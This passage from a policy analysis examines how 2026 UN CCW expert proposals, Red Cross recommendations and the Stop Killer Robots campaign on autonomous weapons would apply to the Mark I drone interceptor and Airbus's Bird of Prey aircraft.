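Amoroso and Tamburrini base their proposal on differences like these. They think a single standard for all weapons would be either too loose for attacks in places where civilians live or too strict for systems that shoot down rockets. They suggest a strict default with exceptions that states would agree on internationally. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

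| Level | Who does what | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Exception, for example if a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Possible exception for defending occupied sites or vehicles |
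| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

Each exception would be an "if-then" rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves, and the "then" part sets the level of control. At every level, people must be able to prevent unlawful attacks, someone must be answerable, and a human must make the moral decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as examples of systems for which L4 might be enough.

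A Mark I launcher at a staffed power station may qualify for the same exception, but a veto is a weaker safeguard there than it is for Iron Dome. Iron Dome mostly shoots at rockets, which follow a path that no airliner or helicopter flies. A propeller-driven drone is much easier to confuse with a light aircraft.

Bird of Prey is harder to place. Its permission setup corresponds to L3, already below the default, and its veto setup to L4. Defending an occupied site would count in favour of L4. But Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering (waiting in the air for targets), swarming and software that learns as compelling reasons for more human control. They do not say how much control is enough when a loitering aircraft is also defending people.

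## How do the UN talks and the Stop Killer Robots position apply to such a missile?

A Mark I that an operator fires at a chosen drone probably falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons that UN experts agreed in September 2026. Airbus's Bird of Prey meets the definition when it attacks unless the operator objects, and perhaps even when it needs the operator's permission to attack. The definition is not law. The experts, the Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign have not proposed a ban that would clearly cover any of these uses against drones.

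### What states agreed in November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers and landmines. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties held expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

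In 2023 the parties asked this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The next meetings are due in March and August 2027.

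Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

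European governments differ too. At the same meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while the UK praised the experts' report and asked only for a new mandate that could "command broad support". France and Germany had already said they were ready to negotiate. But France also holds that the degree and timing of human control depend on the weapon and the mission, according to *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, the law centre at the US military academy at West Point.

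Because of the consensus rule, the United States or Russia could still block a binding treaty in 2028, so some observers suggest negotiating outside the CCW. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, but these could include many of Frankenburg's likely customers in Europe.

### Estonia and the countries that make the missile

In 2018 Estonia and Finland gave the expert group a joint paper on how to categorise autonomous weapons and keep them under human control. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 signatories that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The signatories included Finland but not Estonia.

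Latvia, Poland and the UK, which also have a stake in the Mark I, did not sign either. Latvia hosts Frankenburg's factory, a state arms group may build the missile in Poland, and the UK has paid for some of its development. Germany, where Airbus tested Bird of Prey, did sign. Countries close to Russia may fear rules that Russia would ignore, although Finland signed and has a longer border with Russia than any of them.

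Support for negotiations has grown since then. By September 2026, more than 70 states had backed the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), so the 2025 list does not show where Estonia stood a year later. Estonia, a party to the CCW, could have blocked the November decision but did not. Neither these facts nor Salm's former post in Estonia's defence ministry shows Frankenburg's own view.

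### The experts' definition

Paragraph 25 of the experts' report contains what the group calls a working characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has four parts:

- One or more weapons and technological components are "operating together".
- The combination is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
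- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A missile for shooting down uncrewed drones may still meet the condition about loss of life, because the group understood the paragraph to cover what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose or primary function. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained this shortly before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of attack, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

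A Mark I could bring down a light aircraft and kill the pilot, so on the chair's reading it doesn't matter that Frankenburg built the missile to destroy drones, or that a customer uses it only for defence. Similarly, under an earlier draft by the CCW GGE (2025), a lethal system still counted as one even if someone could also use it only to destroy objects.

A government that wants its air defences outside the definition could dispute this reading, because the chair gave it orally. States still disagreed about the question on 31 August, when South Korea suggested adding "lethal force" to the definition and Panama objected that the law of armed conflict also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's debate, includes both statements.

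The definition excludes a weapon that people have sent against a specific target or a "specific group of targets", an exception that matters even more for a fire-and-forget missile. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The exception does not apply if people choose only a class of targets, such as all Shaheds, and the system picks objects from that class. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction.

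Ireland called the exception a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. Brazil wanted the text to take account of the time and circumstances of the attack. Germany thought this might help those who feared the definition would be too narrow if it left out fire-and-forget systems. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had chosen each target in the group. The chair's wording stayed in the text, along with an explanation that people must have determined the group themselves.

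Sari sees a different problem in the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which tied them closely to the weapon. The new phrase could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and any of several weapons attacks. In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it.

The Mark I works in this kind of network, so the definition would apply to whatever combination a customer assembles. A radar could become part of a weapon system in one country but not in another. Sari notes that states might then have to review such equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

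### What the experts would ban and restrict

The report follows what a CCW (2025) working paper calls a "two-tier" approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report affirms international humanitarian law and related prohibitions. That law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A crew can aim a Mark I at a single drone, so a ban on this basis would not cover it.

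The restrictions are more relevant to Frankenburg's customers. The report calls for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and clear responsibility for its use. Under the report, people must also be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Frankenburg considers a few hours of training enough, but that may not give an operator this understanding.

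How much human control the report requires is open to interpretation. In March several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Before the adoption, Türkiye said that it did not read the report as requiring constant, direct human control, and that it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission limits that a person had authorised in advance. An armed force could defend Bird of Prey's veto setup in the same way, by arguing that a commander authorises the patrol and its limits and the aircraft attacks within them.

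The draft text places few demands on arms makers. The chair, In den Bosch, removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, had covered manufacturing among other issues. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the draft did not cover transfers of such weapons, a gap clearly relevant to Frankenburg, which hopes to export missiles across NATO. The United Nations transcript of 3 September records both countries' statements, as well as France's reminder that the text was not a treaty.

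In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the final report for not reflecting all the group's progress, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The Red Cross position

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed adding two stricter rules to the experts' draft. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military wherever they are. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, again called for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

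Since 2021, the organisation has also recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and human supervision that leaves time to intervene and switch the weapon off.

A Shahed is a military objective by nature, so an interceptor that attacks only Shaheds would respect the limit on targets. It is difficult to ensure that it attacks nothing else. As the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains, the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not to its category. Mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets, but an attacker still has to verify that a sensor has found a launcher and not an ice-cream van. The equivalent error for the Mark I would be mistaking a light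 aircraft or a police drone for a Shahed.

The ICRC's 2021 position also suggests confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Interceptors often protect cities and power stations, so a strict version of this limit would rule out automatic fire where defenders most want it. However, the ICRC gives this limit as an example, and states could choose a different one for interceptors.

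### The Stop Killer Robots position

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty with a similar structure. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and require states to keep meaningful human control over all others. It could still allow some weapons that pick their own targets, if those targets are objects.

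In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued that states should turn the experts' text into a legally binding instrument. The campaign's *Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The campaign called the November mandate "watered-down" because it did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

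The campaign also organised a discussion with investors in Geneva on 2 September, according to a list of events from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Frankenburg depends on private investment, but the discussion was about autonomous weapons in general. The campaign's statements to the experts were also about rules for all such weapons, so applying them to the Mark I is an inference and does not imply a dispute between the campaign and the company.

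### Three ways to fire the missile

The table applies the three sets of proposals to the missile and the aircraft. It assumes that the intended target is an attack drone.

| Case | Experts' definition | Would a proposed ban apply? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator fires a Mark I at a chosen drone | Probably outside | No | Whether the missile follows the drone the operator chose |
| Bird of Prey fires after approval | Probably inside if it also has a veto setup | Probably not | Whether an ability counts while it is switched off |
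| Bird of Prey fires unless stopped | Inside | Probably not under the experts' or Red Cross proposals; possibly under the campaign's | Whether the operator has time to object |

When an operator fires a Mark I at a particular drone, the exception applies because the operator has chosen the target. Ireland's objection has little force in this case because the flight is so short. The case is less clear if the missile locks on after launch and another aircraft is close to the drone.

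If the launcher's software has an automatic mode, the missile, launcher and software can together attack without a person, even while an operator is firing each shot. The chair's emphasis on capability would include them in the definition, but the exception for chosen targets would exclude them. It makes more sense to let the exception prevail, since otherwise it would almost never apply to systems with an automatic mode. Even if the weapon fell outside the definition, its crew would still have to obey the ordinary law of armed conflict.

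A Bird of Prey that could attack only after approval would fall outside the definition, because it would always need a person to intervene. But if the aircraft also has the veto setup, it remains capable of attacking without intervention even while it waits for approval, so the chair's reading would probably include it, as the Pentagon's directive would.

Airbus could reply that an operator who approves an attack has chosen a specific target, so the exception applies. A critic could answer that the software chose the drone and the operator merely agreed. Airbus's argument is stronger if the operator has a camera image and time to study it, rather than only a label.

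The ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration would apply to this aircraft if states treated it as autonomous. An operator's approval of each shot would largely satisfy the demand for supervision. Stop Killer Robots would presumably ask, as the critic does, whether the operator knows enough to refuse a shot.

**Bird of Prey with a veto** falls most clearly within the experts' definition. The aircraft finds, selects and attacks the drone, and an operator who does not use the veto has not intervened. A government could still argue that the definition excludes it by rejecting the chair's view on loss of life and saying that destroying a drone kills nobody.

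The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply to attacks on drones. It might apply if an armed force set the aircraft to hunt crewed helicopters, because the attack would probably kill the crew even though the helicopter itself is an object. Whether the ban on unpredictable weapons applied would depend on how reliably the software tells drones from other aircraft. Airbus's test in March involved a single target drone.

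The limits on use would be harder to meet. A buyer would have to use the aircraft only against attack drones, limit its patrols to times and places where the commander knows what else is flying, and give the operator enough time to stop an attack, which an operator facing ten jet-powered drones at once would not have.

Under the campaign's proposal, the same lack of time could mean the missile is banned rather than restricted, because any system that people cannot meaningfully control would be unlawful, whatever it attacks. An operator's veto might count as meaningful control when the target is one slow drone above an empty sea, but probably not when there are ten fast ones near an airport. A treaty based on this standard would have to set how many attacks one operator may supervise at once, or leave that decision to each armed force.
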